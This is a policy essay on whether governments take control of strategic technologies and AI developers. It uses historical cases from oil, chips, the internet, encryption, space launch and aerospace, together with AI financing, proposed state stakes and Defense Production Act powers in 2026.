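Revenue is also a weaker motive for nationalising AI developers than for nationalising oil. An oil exporter that seizes a field can sell the oil at the world price immediately. Much of an AI developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which may never arrive if customers and staff leave after a takeover. In the United States, the leading developers are also domestic companies, and courts and Congress limit what a president can take. On the evidence from oil and railways, these conditions make nationalisation for revenue unlikely.

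The oil studies apply better to a country that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre. The company cannot move the building, and the government may come to resent how the profits are split. But seizing the data centre could gain the government little more than the chips if the company kept its models elsewhere.

Britain's investment in Anglo-Persian is a closer precedent for a government dealing with a domestic AI developer than Iran's later nationalisation of the company. The British state supplied new capital, left the managers in place, and got a supply contract and a veto in return. Current proposals for government stakes in AI firms have a similar structure. A rarely used veto gives the state little day-to-day control, but it may be enough for a government whose main fear is that the company will one day sell to someone else.

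## Why did computing, the internet, encryption and space launch move towards private control?

The US government was the first big customer, the first owner or the main source of expertise for computer chips, the internet, encryption and space launch, and private companies later took over most of the control. This is roughly the reverse of oil nationalisation, in which governments took over an industry that private investors had already built. All four technologies became more important to national security as this happened, so they count against the claim that state control rises with importance.

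### Computer chips

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of material, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government money. The armed forces were then paying for several other ways to shrink electronics, and *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that Kilby's device fitted none of those programmes. The Air Force still gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract.

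In 1962 NASA, the US space agency, chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. The Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Private buyers were sceptical, and IBM decided against using them in its new 360 computers. The government therefore bought almost all of the early output, as figures from the economist John Tilton show.

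| Year | Government share | Shipments to the US government ($ million) | Total shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The government bought more every year, but its share of the market fell because the market grew 78-fold while government purchases grew only 29-fold. Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years.

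Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) write in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that Apollo and Minuteman used over 95% of the chips made in 1965. Tilton puts the whole federal government's share that year at 72%, and his figure for 1963 is much closer to 95%. Counting chips instead of dollars would probably not explain the difference. In the 1950s the armed forces paid about twice as much per device as private customers. If they still did in 1965, their share of chips was below 72%.

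Apollo's part in this is also easy to exaggerate. NASA reports that the project had used about 60% of the world's available integrated circuits by 1963. But the Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's total use at 200,000 chips costing $20–30 each, or $4–6 million. Manufacturers shipped $140 million worth between 1962 and 1965, so military projects must have bought much more than Apollo did.

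While the government was the main customer, it had influence because it set exacting requirements. It also wanted a second supplier for each device, which spread know-how between companies. Its influence shrank with its share of the market. For semiconductors of all kinds, that share peaked at 48% in 1960 and was 12% in 1977.

By then many chipmakers no longer wanted military work. The armed forces needed chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and expected a company to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service. The armed forces were also falling behind the latest technology, so in 1979 the Department of Defense started a programme to develop faster chips. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Slomovic reports that Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out partly because of the likely security restrictions. American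 weapons depended on chips far more than they had in 1962, but the government had less say over the companies that made them.

Private funding had helped to keep the technology out of state hands from the start. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, the switch from which chips are built. Because the government had not paid for the research, Bell Labs could wait until a week before the public announcement to tell the armed forces about the invention.

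### The internet

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Department of Defense started in 1969. In 1983 the department moved its operational military traffic to a separate network. Around the same time, the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, wanted to connect researchers to its supercomputers. According to a podcast by the software company Red Hat, the foundation first paid the Department of Defense $2 million to upgrade ARPANET. It then built its own network, NSFNET, which became the internet's backbone.

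The National Science Foundation paid for the NSFNET backbone, so it could decide who used it. The foundation at first barred commercial traffic, then relaxed its rules as commercial internet providers appeared, according to Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. NSFNET traffic grew from about 1 trillion bytes a month in January 1992 to more than 10 trillion by the end of 1994, according to Living Internet. By November 1992, a third of the connected networks were outside the United States.

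The handover took about five years from 1990, when the foundation began holding workshops on it. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), a history by the organisation that ran the backbone, says that the foundation published a draft plan for comment in 1992 and invited bids in May 1993. Early in 1994 it chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run the points where commercial networks would exchange traffic, and MCI to build a separate network for research. It switched off the old backbone at midnight on 30 April 1995, according to a press release that MacLennan forwarded to a mailing list (*GONE*, 1995). The government stopped paying for a service that companies could now provide, and did not need to ban competitors or find a buyer.

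The handover alone is weak evidence against the claim, because in 1995 the internet had only 16 million users and few officials saw it as vital to national security. The following two decades are stronger evidence. By 2015 the internet probably had more than 3 billion users (Kende, 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*), and banks, power companies and armed forces all relied on it. Yet the US government did not take it back. In 2016 the government even gave up its remaining contract over the internet's central directory of names and addresses.

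### Encryption

For decades after the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, dominated American research on encryption. Banks and other businesses then began to need encryption too. In 1977 the government published the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA.

Anyone can try to read an encrypted message by testing every possible key, the secret number that unlocks it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The standard used 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Critics suspected that the NSA had pushed for a short key because only the NSA could afford a machine to search every possibility. In 1998 campaigners built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

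The NSA was already losing its lead when the standard appeared. Until 1976, two people who wanted to communicate secretly had to share a key beforehand. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way to agree on a key over an open line.

In an example with very small numbers, the two people openly agree on 23 and 5. One secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power of 6, the second raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers, and finding it is impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

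British intelligence had discovered much the same method a few years earlier and kept it secret, but outsiders still found it. Once they published it, any competent programmer could use it.

The NSA tried to slow encryption research outside the agency. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes how the agency privately pressed researchers to withdraw papers, restricted research grants, and used a secrecy law to seize patents. Researchers also voluntarily agreed to let the agency review their papers before publication. But the NSA soon accepted that it could not stop the research, and concentrated on commercial products instead.

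The US government's main tool for limiting encryption was export control. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in the early 1990s companies could export products easily only if their keys were limited to about 40 bits. Trying every 40-bit key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times less work than trying every 56-bit key. Many companies did not want to make separate versions for home and abroad, so the export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States.

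In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock each chip. Investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. The plan failed within a few years. Civil liberties groups objected, foreign customers had no reason to buy a product that American officials could unlock, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

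The export rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge decided in 1996 that computer code counts as speech, and in May 1999 an appeal panel ruled two to one that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The full appeal court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

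The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to exporters. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. From January 2000, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

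### Space launch

Private contractors built the Saturn V Moon rocket and the space shuttle, but NASA owned the vehicles and made the main design decisions. It usually paid the contractors' costs plus a fee, so the government bore most of the risk of going over budget.

In 2006, under a new arrangement, NASA promised SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones towards carrying cargo to the International Space Station. The companies would own the vehicles and raise the rest of the money themselves. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough, and NASA ended its agreement with the company in 2007. SpaceX delivered cargo to the station in 2012 and astronauts in 2020. For the nine years before that crewed flight, Americans could get there only on Russian spacecraft.

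SpaceX spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, while NASA estimated that its own traditional approach would have cost nearly $4 billion. This saving fits the theory of Hart and colleagues, since a contract for putting a given load into a given orbit is fairly easy to write.

The armed forces now depend on SpaceX too. In April 2025 the US Space Force assigned the company 28 of 54 planned launches of its most demanding payloads, worth about $5.9 billion of a $13.7 billion total. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, got 19 and Blue Origin seven.

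This dependence creates a risk that a supplier will threaten to withhold its service to extract concessions. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the only American spacecraft then taking astronauts to the station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The government can reduce this risk by spreading its orders among several companies, but a rival needs years to develop a reliable rocket.

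When Leung wrote in 2019, nearly all aerospace companies, including SpaceX, still relied on government contracts to stay in business. SpaceX has since become less dependent on NASA. Musk said in June 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of the company's expected $15.5 billion in revenue that year. The NASA figure does not include military contracts.

### Why the state lost or gave up control

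Four explanations come up repeatedly in these histories, and each fits some of the cases better than others.

| | Chips | Internet | Encryption | Space launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand outgrew the state's | Yes, in the 1960s | Yes, in the 1990s | Yes, in the 1990s | Only after the shift to private ownership |
| Foreign suppliers | Became serious rivals later | Many networks abroad by 1992 | Strong pressure on export rules | Competed for commercial launches |
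| Easy copying | No | Yes, for its published standards | Yes | No |
| Legal defeats | No | No | Yes, but not final | No |

Commercial demand best explains the move towards private control, because a government loses bargaining power as other customers arrive. Demand has this effect only if the law lets companies serve those customers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private competitors, but Congress passed no similar ban for chips or the internet. Demand cannot explain the change in space launch, where the government was still the main customer when it let SpaceX own the rockets. NASA chose private ownership because it wanted cheaper transport.

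By 1999 companies in about 35 other countries sold encryption products, so strict American restrictions cost domestic companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it.

Easy copying cannot explain private control in general, because chips and rockets are very hard to copy. How easily a technology can be copied matters more for whether a state can keep it from its rivals.

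The government's legal defeats probably had the smallest effect. Bernstein's case put pressure on the government, but the appeal court withdrew his main victory before the rules changed. The government had also begun relaxing the rules in 1996, before any appeal court had ruled on them.

### Leung's study of states, firms and researchers

In a thesis, Leung asked whether the politics of "strategic general purpose technologies" follow a pattern. These technologies have many uses, great economic value and a large effect on national security. Leung scored seven candidates on those three properties and chose to study aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography (the science behind encryption) in the United States.

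The model's three actors are the state, firms, and researchers at universities and nonprofit institutions. It follows them as a technology first shows promise, then spreads commercially, and finally comes under the control of a few large firms that clash with the state. Leung used laws, official reports, company statements and earlier histories to judge how each actor's resources and limits changed.

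| Source of influence | What the model predicts | What happened in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Firms replace the state as the main funder | Happened in all three |
| Ability to innovate | Moves from the state and researchers to firms | Firms gained in all three |
| Power to make law | The state uses it more | Increased in biotechnology and cryptography; aerospace was already heavily regulated |
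| Public concern | Limits the state and firms, and helps researchers | Mixed |

In all three cases, the state became more dependent on technology that firms had developed and tried harder to stop those firms from spreading it abroad. Researchers were most influential at the beginning, when progress depended on basic discoveries. They lost influence as firms turned those discoveries into products, although cryptographers remained vocal critics of government policy.

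Leung's thesis predicted that the United States would increasingly restrict AI firms, especially through export controls, which it has since applied to some models. This was a useful forecast at a time when many people thought AI firms were becoming too powerful to regulate. The thesis also predicted that firms would divide over whether to sell to the armed forces, and that AI researchers would lose political influence.

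The study is less helpful on whether states take over strategic technologies. Its definition requires that developers can make large direct profits, so it excludes technologies that only a government would pay for. Nuclear technology, the clearest example of a state monopoly, was left out because it scored low on general purpose uses. Leung also refined the model using the same three cases later used to test it, which partly explains why it fits them well.

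### Controlling the uses instead of the technology

Defenders of the claim can reply that the state wanted to use these technologies in war and keep them from its enemies, and that it kept the power to do both without needing to own them. Slomovic lists four sets of rules that applied to military chips in the 1980s: secrecy classifications, arms-export licences, export licences for dual-use goods, and contract terms that limited what companies could publish. The armed forces kept their own networks when the internet went commercial. The NSA still approves the encryption that protects American secrets, and companies still need a federal licence to launch a rocket.

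Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is coming under government authority like "every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". The four cases support this only if "authority" covers everything from owning a technology to reviewing some of its exports, and almost no evidence could count against a claim that broad.

The reply is strongest on exports of physical goods. The US government can still stop a company from shipping a rocket engine or an advanced chip to a rival country. It was much less successful at controlling encryption, which anyone could send abroad as a file or rewrite from a published description.

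The state's control of its own military uses is weaker evidence of control over the technology than it seems, because any customer can decide how to use what it has bought. That control also depends on the supplier. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. The US Department of Defense later gained more say, but only by buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract with SpaceX.

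The state also lost a good deal of control over the domestic use of encryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone in a national security case. Apple openly refused and continued to sell the same phones. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

The argument about uses therefore supports only a weaker claim, that states try to secure their own access to an important technology and keep it from rivals. They can often do this through contracts and export controls, without deciding how companies develop the technology.

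With AI, securing a government's own access can conflict with denying access to its rivals. Grogan argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give governments control because a government with its own copy does not need a supplier's permission. But its rivals can download the same model. Leung expected export controls to have limited effect on AI software for much the same reason that they failed to contain encryption. However, frontier AI depends on scarce chips, which a state can restrict much as it restricted uranium.

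## Does rising cost bring the state in?

Expensive technologies do not always move towards state control. NASA let SpaceX own its rockets partly because that was cheaper. Private companies do most of the development of new medicines, even though estimates of the average cost of each, including failures, run from several hundred million dollars to more than $2 billion. Governments license medicines because they can harm patients, and would do so even if medicines were cheap to develop.

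Cost does matter when private money runs out and a government still badly wants the product. The US and Chinese governments badly want frontier AI, but private money for it has not run out so far. Developers have raised enormous sums from investors, although OpenAI was finding this harder by December 2026.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The best-known expensive technologies under state control are the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares their costs with those of federal research on energy technology. The rough figures for 2026 adjust for a rise in prices of about half since 2008.

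| | Cost in 2008 dollars | Rough cost in 2026 dollars | Peak year, share of US output | Peak year, share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $33 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $147 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $177 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The bomb's final cost cannot explain why the Army took over the project, because nobody at the time expected the bomb to cost that much. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, roughly a fifteenth of the final bill. State control came first and made the high cost possible. By February 1944, congressional leaders were giving the War Department virtually unlimited funds while knowing almost nothing about the work.

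Energy research cost more in total than Apollo, though over a much longer period, and the government did not take over the energy companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, while new energy technology had to sell to private buyers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the government did support some very large energy projects that industry found too risky. It did so mainly through the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

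### Concorde and its American rival

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, is a clearer test of the effect of cost because it had almost no military use. When Britain and France signed the treaty to build it in 1962, they expected development to cost about £150–170 million. Aircraft companies would not risk that much on an airliner that might not sell, so the two governments paid. By the time Concorde entered service in 1976, the bill had passed £1 billion, partly because of inflation, and only the two countries' own airlines had bought it.

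The British and French governments paid for Concorde, which gave them joint control over whether the project continued. A new British government wanted to cancel it in 1964 but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause and that France could take it to court. The British manufacturer stayed privately owned throughout the development. Britain nationalised it in 1977, along with most of the aircraft industry, as part of a wider Labour programme.

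The United States was meanwhile paying most of the development costs of a larger supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707. In March 1971 Congress stopped the funding, Boeing cancelled the aircraft, and no private investor took it over. The government had become involved because the project was so expensive, and it withdrew partly for the same reason, since the country did not need a supersonic airliner.

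### One engine and two rescues

Britain could not manage so easily without Rolls-Royce, which made engines for the Royal Air Force, foreign air forces and many airlines. In 1968 the company agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price. The light carbon-fibre fan blades it planned to use failed bird-strike tests, and it had to switch to titanium. Within about two years the expected development cost rose from roughly £65 million to £170 million. Each engine would also cost more to make than Lockheed had agreed to pay.

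The government had already promised about £47 million towards development without taking ownership, and it offered more in late 1970. This wasn't enough, and Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in February 1971. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to power promising not to rescue failing companies, but it nationalised the engine business within weeks of the bankruptcy. It left out the car business, which had no military value. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the engine company to private investors in 1987 and kept a golden share that protected limits on foreign ownership.

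Rolls-Royce's engines had been important to Britain's defence for decades while the company was private. The government nationalised it in 1971, when it ran out of money. This is good evidence that cost can lead to nationalisation even when importance hasn't changed, but importance probably explains why the government didn't let the company close.

The same engine led to a much lighter intervention in the United States. Lockheed had no other engine for the TriStar and was short of cash. In August 1971 Congress agreed, by one vote in the Senate, to let the government guarantee up to $250 million of Lockheed's bank loans. Lockheed repaid the loans and remained a private company. The cases differ, since Rolls-Royce had already collapsed and Lockheed had not, but they suggest that a government has cheaper options if it acts before a bankruptcy than if it acts afterwards.

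### What AI costs and who pays

Private spending on AI is now far larger than spending on either of the great American state projects. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

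In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output. The same share of today's economy of roughly $32 trillion would be about $128 billion, which the four companies now spend in less than two months. This comparison somewhat overstates American spending on AI, because some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing or Amazon's warehouses, and the companies build in many countries.

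Training a single model costs much less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so growth at that rate from $100 million would bring the cost to between $1.6 billion and $15 billion by 2026. Most of the larger bill is for computers that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

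Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 was the largest on record. It also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Anthropic (2026), the two sales raised about $119.5 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to existing shareholders. Anthropic's own proceeds were more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

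Rising cost can also make state control of frontier AI less likely in countries that cannot afford to build it. *Sovereign by necessity* concludes that building frontier AI at home is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. A middle-sized country that considers AI vital to its security may still be unable to afford a competitive developer, whatever powers its laws give it.

### The strain on private money

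The big technology companies are using up the cash that made this spending easy. Fitzgerald calculates that their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was about $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than in the year before. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13% in one day in October after disappointing results. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion.

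OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has no older business to pay for its AI. At the end of November, its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. In its latest quarter it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*).

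OpenAI is also having trouble raising more money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December. Investors complained about how fast it spends and how little it tells them about its accounts.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That is nearly three years' worth of losses at the 2026 rate, so the losses don't mean that OpenAI is about to fail. Its future bills are the greater worry. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments to pay for computing at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly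 four times its current revenue. To meet these commitments, OpenAI needs very fast growth, much more outside money or easier terms from its suppliers.

### The price of one leading developer

The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, so market value is a sensible starting point for the price of a takeover. ABC News put Anthropic's value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, based on a closing price of $97.17 a share. By 4 December the shares were at about $120, which is 45% above the offer price of $83 and puts the company's value at about $2.2 trillion.

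This figure is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower value for the same day, probably because the two reports count shares differently. Using the lower share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on 4 December. The table includes an assumed premium of 30%, because a buyer would usually have to offer shareholders more than the market price. It takes the US defence budget as $1 trillion, about its level in the 2026 fiscal year.

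| Purchase | Price | Compared with the defence budget | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, higher share count | $2.2 trillion | 2.2 times | 66 times |
| The same, with a 30% premium | $2.8 trillion | 2.8 times | 85 times |
| Anthropic, lower share count | $1.6 trillion | 1.6 times | 49 times |
| OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | 0.9 times | 26 times |

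Buying one leading developer would therefore cost dozens of times as much as building the atomic bomb. But the comparison exaggerates the burden, because the government would own a company afterwards, whereas the Manhattan Project's money paid for wages, materials and plants with no commercial value at the time. If the government borrowed $2.2 trillion at an assumed 4.5%, it would pay about $99 billion a year in interest, roughly a tenth of the defence budget. It could use any profits to offset the interest, but it would also bear the loss if staff and customers left and the company's value fell.

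Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its price has more than doubled since then. A rising price discourages a government buyout much more than it discourages licensing, export controls or secrecy rules, which the government can usually impose without buying anything.

### If investors stopped paying

Private capital removes the financing reason for state control only while investors expect to profit. If they lost confidence, the government still might not have to step in, because frontier development could slow until it cost less, or Google or Microsoft could buy a single failed developer. Such a rescue would be less likely if the whole industry collapsed, because the collapse would also hurt the likely buyers, whose spare cash is already shrinking.

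A crash would also make a takeover much cheaper. If Anthropic's shares fell by 90%, buying the whole company at the market price would cost about $220 billion, less than a quarter of the annual defence budget. Governments are most likely to be offered large companies at low prices when those companies look least worth owning, as when Britain bought Rolls-Royce's engine business after the company had failed.

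The American rescues of 2008 and 2009 show how a government can gain temporary control of companies by rescuing them. The government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG and about 61% of the carmaker General Motors. General Motors could not survive without government loans, so the government was able to push out the company's chief executive in March 2009, more than three months before it became the majority owner. By the end of 2013 the government had sold its ordinary shares in both companies, and private owners had taken over again.

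An AI rescue might follow the same course, or it might last longer if officials decided they needed the models for defence. If the government wanted to save only the services that the armed forces use, it could keep paying for those and leave the rest to creditors, much as Britain separated engines from cars.

Fear of government control can reduce private investment. Landymore reports that worries about a regulatory crackdown after Democrats won the November midterm elections had helped lower AI companies' share prices. If such fears cut off enough funding, the state could end up paying for companies that investors would otherwise have supported. No leading developer had reached that point by December 2026.

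### Government shares without a buyout

A government can take a stake in a company for far less than a takeover would cost, and the Trump administration has done this often. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026. Intel is the best-known example. It lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 while trying to build new chip factories, and in August 2025 it agreed to give the government shares in return for $8.9 billion.

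Most of that was not new support. About $5.7 billion came from grants the government had already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and the remaining $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for defence. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, whereas Britain's 1914 stake in Anglo-Persian came with a veto. One clause does discourage Intel from giving up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, by letting the government buy up to another 5% of the company at $20 a share if that happens.

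U.S. Steel gave the government much more power through a much smaller holding. To win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, the company granted the government a golden share that lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed by far the largest stakes in AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, have seats on company boards and pay dividends to Americans. A firm that paid by issuing new shares would have to double its share count, halving each existing owner's stake. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $1.1 trillion at December's price, and the government would pay nothing for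 it.

With half of the votes, the fund could block most decisions that need a majority of shareholders, and with a few allies it could choose the board. The government's control would depend on who appointed the fund's managers and whether they took its instructions. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the plan as nationalisation and warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Congress has not passed the bill, and Trump could veto it if it did. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

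Trump liked the general idea of public stakes. On 5 June he said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making Americans "a partnership in this revolution". *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he was still exploring such investments later that month. Trump described the financial benefit to the public but set out no voting rights or vetoes.

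OpenAI had raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier. In early July, Deutscher reported that the company had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in itself. At the March valuation, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Altman's version would have other leading developers give 5% to US sovereign funds too. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

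A deal with OpenAI might have needed an act of Congress, and there was no public sign of a signed agreement by early December.

| Stake or proposal | Size | Decision rights | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters | Completed in 2025 |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Completed in 2025 |
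| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI firms | Votes and board seats | Not passed |
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | No firm plan announced |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Not specified | No agreement announced |

An ordinary 5% holding would give the government little power over which models OpenAI builds or releases. Even a much smaller holding could be enough to stop a release if it came with a golden share like U.S. Steel's. The government's power would depend more on the terms of the holding than on its size, and nobody has published any terms for OpenAI.

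High cost does not explain these proposals well either. OpenAI first offered a stake when it could still raise private money easily, and both Sanders and Trump wanted the public to share in the profits from AI. Lichtenberg objects that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year is a bailout, which would be true if the government paid for its shares. A gift of existing or newly issued shares, however, puts no public money into the company.

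But the gift could make a later bailout more likely. A government with tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI shares would lose money if the company failed, and officials would have to explain the loss to voters. Britain had a similar problem with Rolls-Royce, because it had already put public money into the RB211 engine before the company collapsed.

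## Could the United States lawfully take over an AI company?

Congress could take over an AI company by passing a law and paying the owners. The president probably could not do it alone. Existing laws let the government demand information, have its orders for a product filled first, restrict exports or refuse to buy, but none of them clearly lets it seize a whole developer. President Trump said in September 2026 that these laws were enough to control dangerous AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested the laws on frontier models.

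*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer et al., 2021) surveyed the government's options and ranked them by how likely officials were to use them for national security. Research funding and export controls came near the top, and the Defense Production Act and nuclear secrecy near the bottom. The Defense Production Act's ranking now looks too low, since one administration has used it to collect information from AI developers and another has threatened to use it against Anthropic.

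### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy, space and critical infrastructure.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act only lets the president demand information from companies. A 2023 order used it to require AI developers to report continuously on training, security and test results. This was unusual, because officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) still thought the main legal objections to the order were weak.

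Title III of the Act offers loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments, with conditions that bind only the companies that take the money. The programme is also small by AI standards. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that its fund can carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, and that spending more than $50 million on subsidies and purchases to fix one shortage requires an act of Congress.

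Title I is much more forceful. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, so an AI developer would have to serve the government first when computing power is short. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and make companies accept contracts. A company that wilfully refuses to obey commits a crime. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the power to prioritise government orders well established and the other powers largely untested.

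Bullock and colleagues described how a president could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to create a partial licensing system, by allocating scarce chips only to developers that meet the government's conditions. They thought this unlikely, because it would be far more aggressive than anything presidents had done with the Act. In the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict production.

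Title I is unclear on whether the government can demand something that a company does not already make. Some agencies believe it can. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report by the former military appeals judge James Baker, argues that if Congress meant to grant this power, it should have said so clearly.

This uncertainty matters for AI because a government may want a model without its restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it threatened Anthropic in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Rozenshtein distinguishes two such demands. If the government only wants the company to drop limits in its contract, the model stays the same and the Act's broad wording on allocation probably helps the government, though the company could reply that the limits are part of the service it sells. The government's case is weaker if it wants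 the company to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks, because that is much more like demanding a new product.

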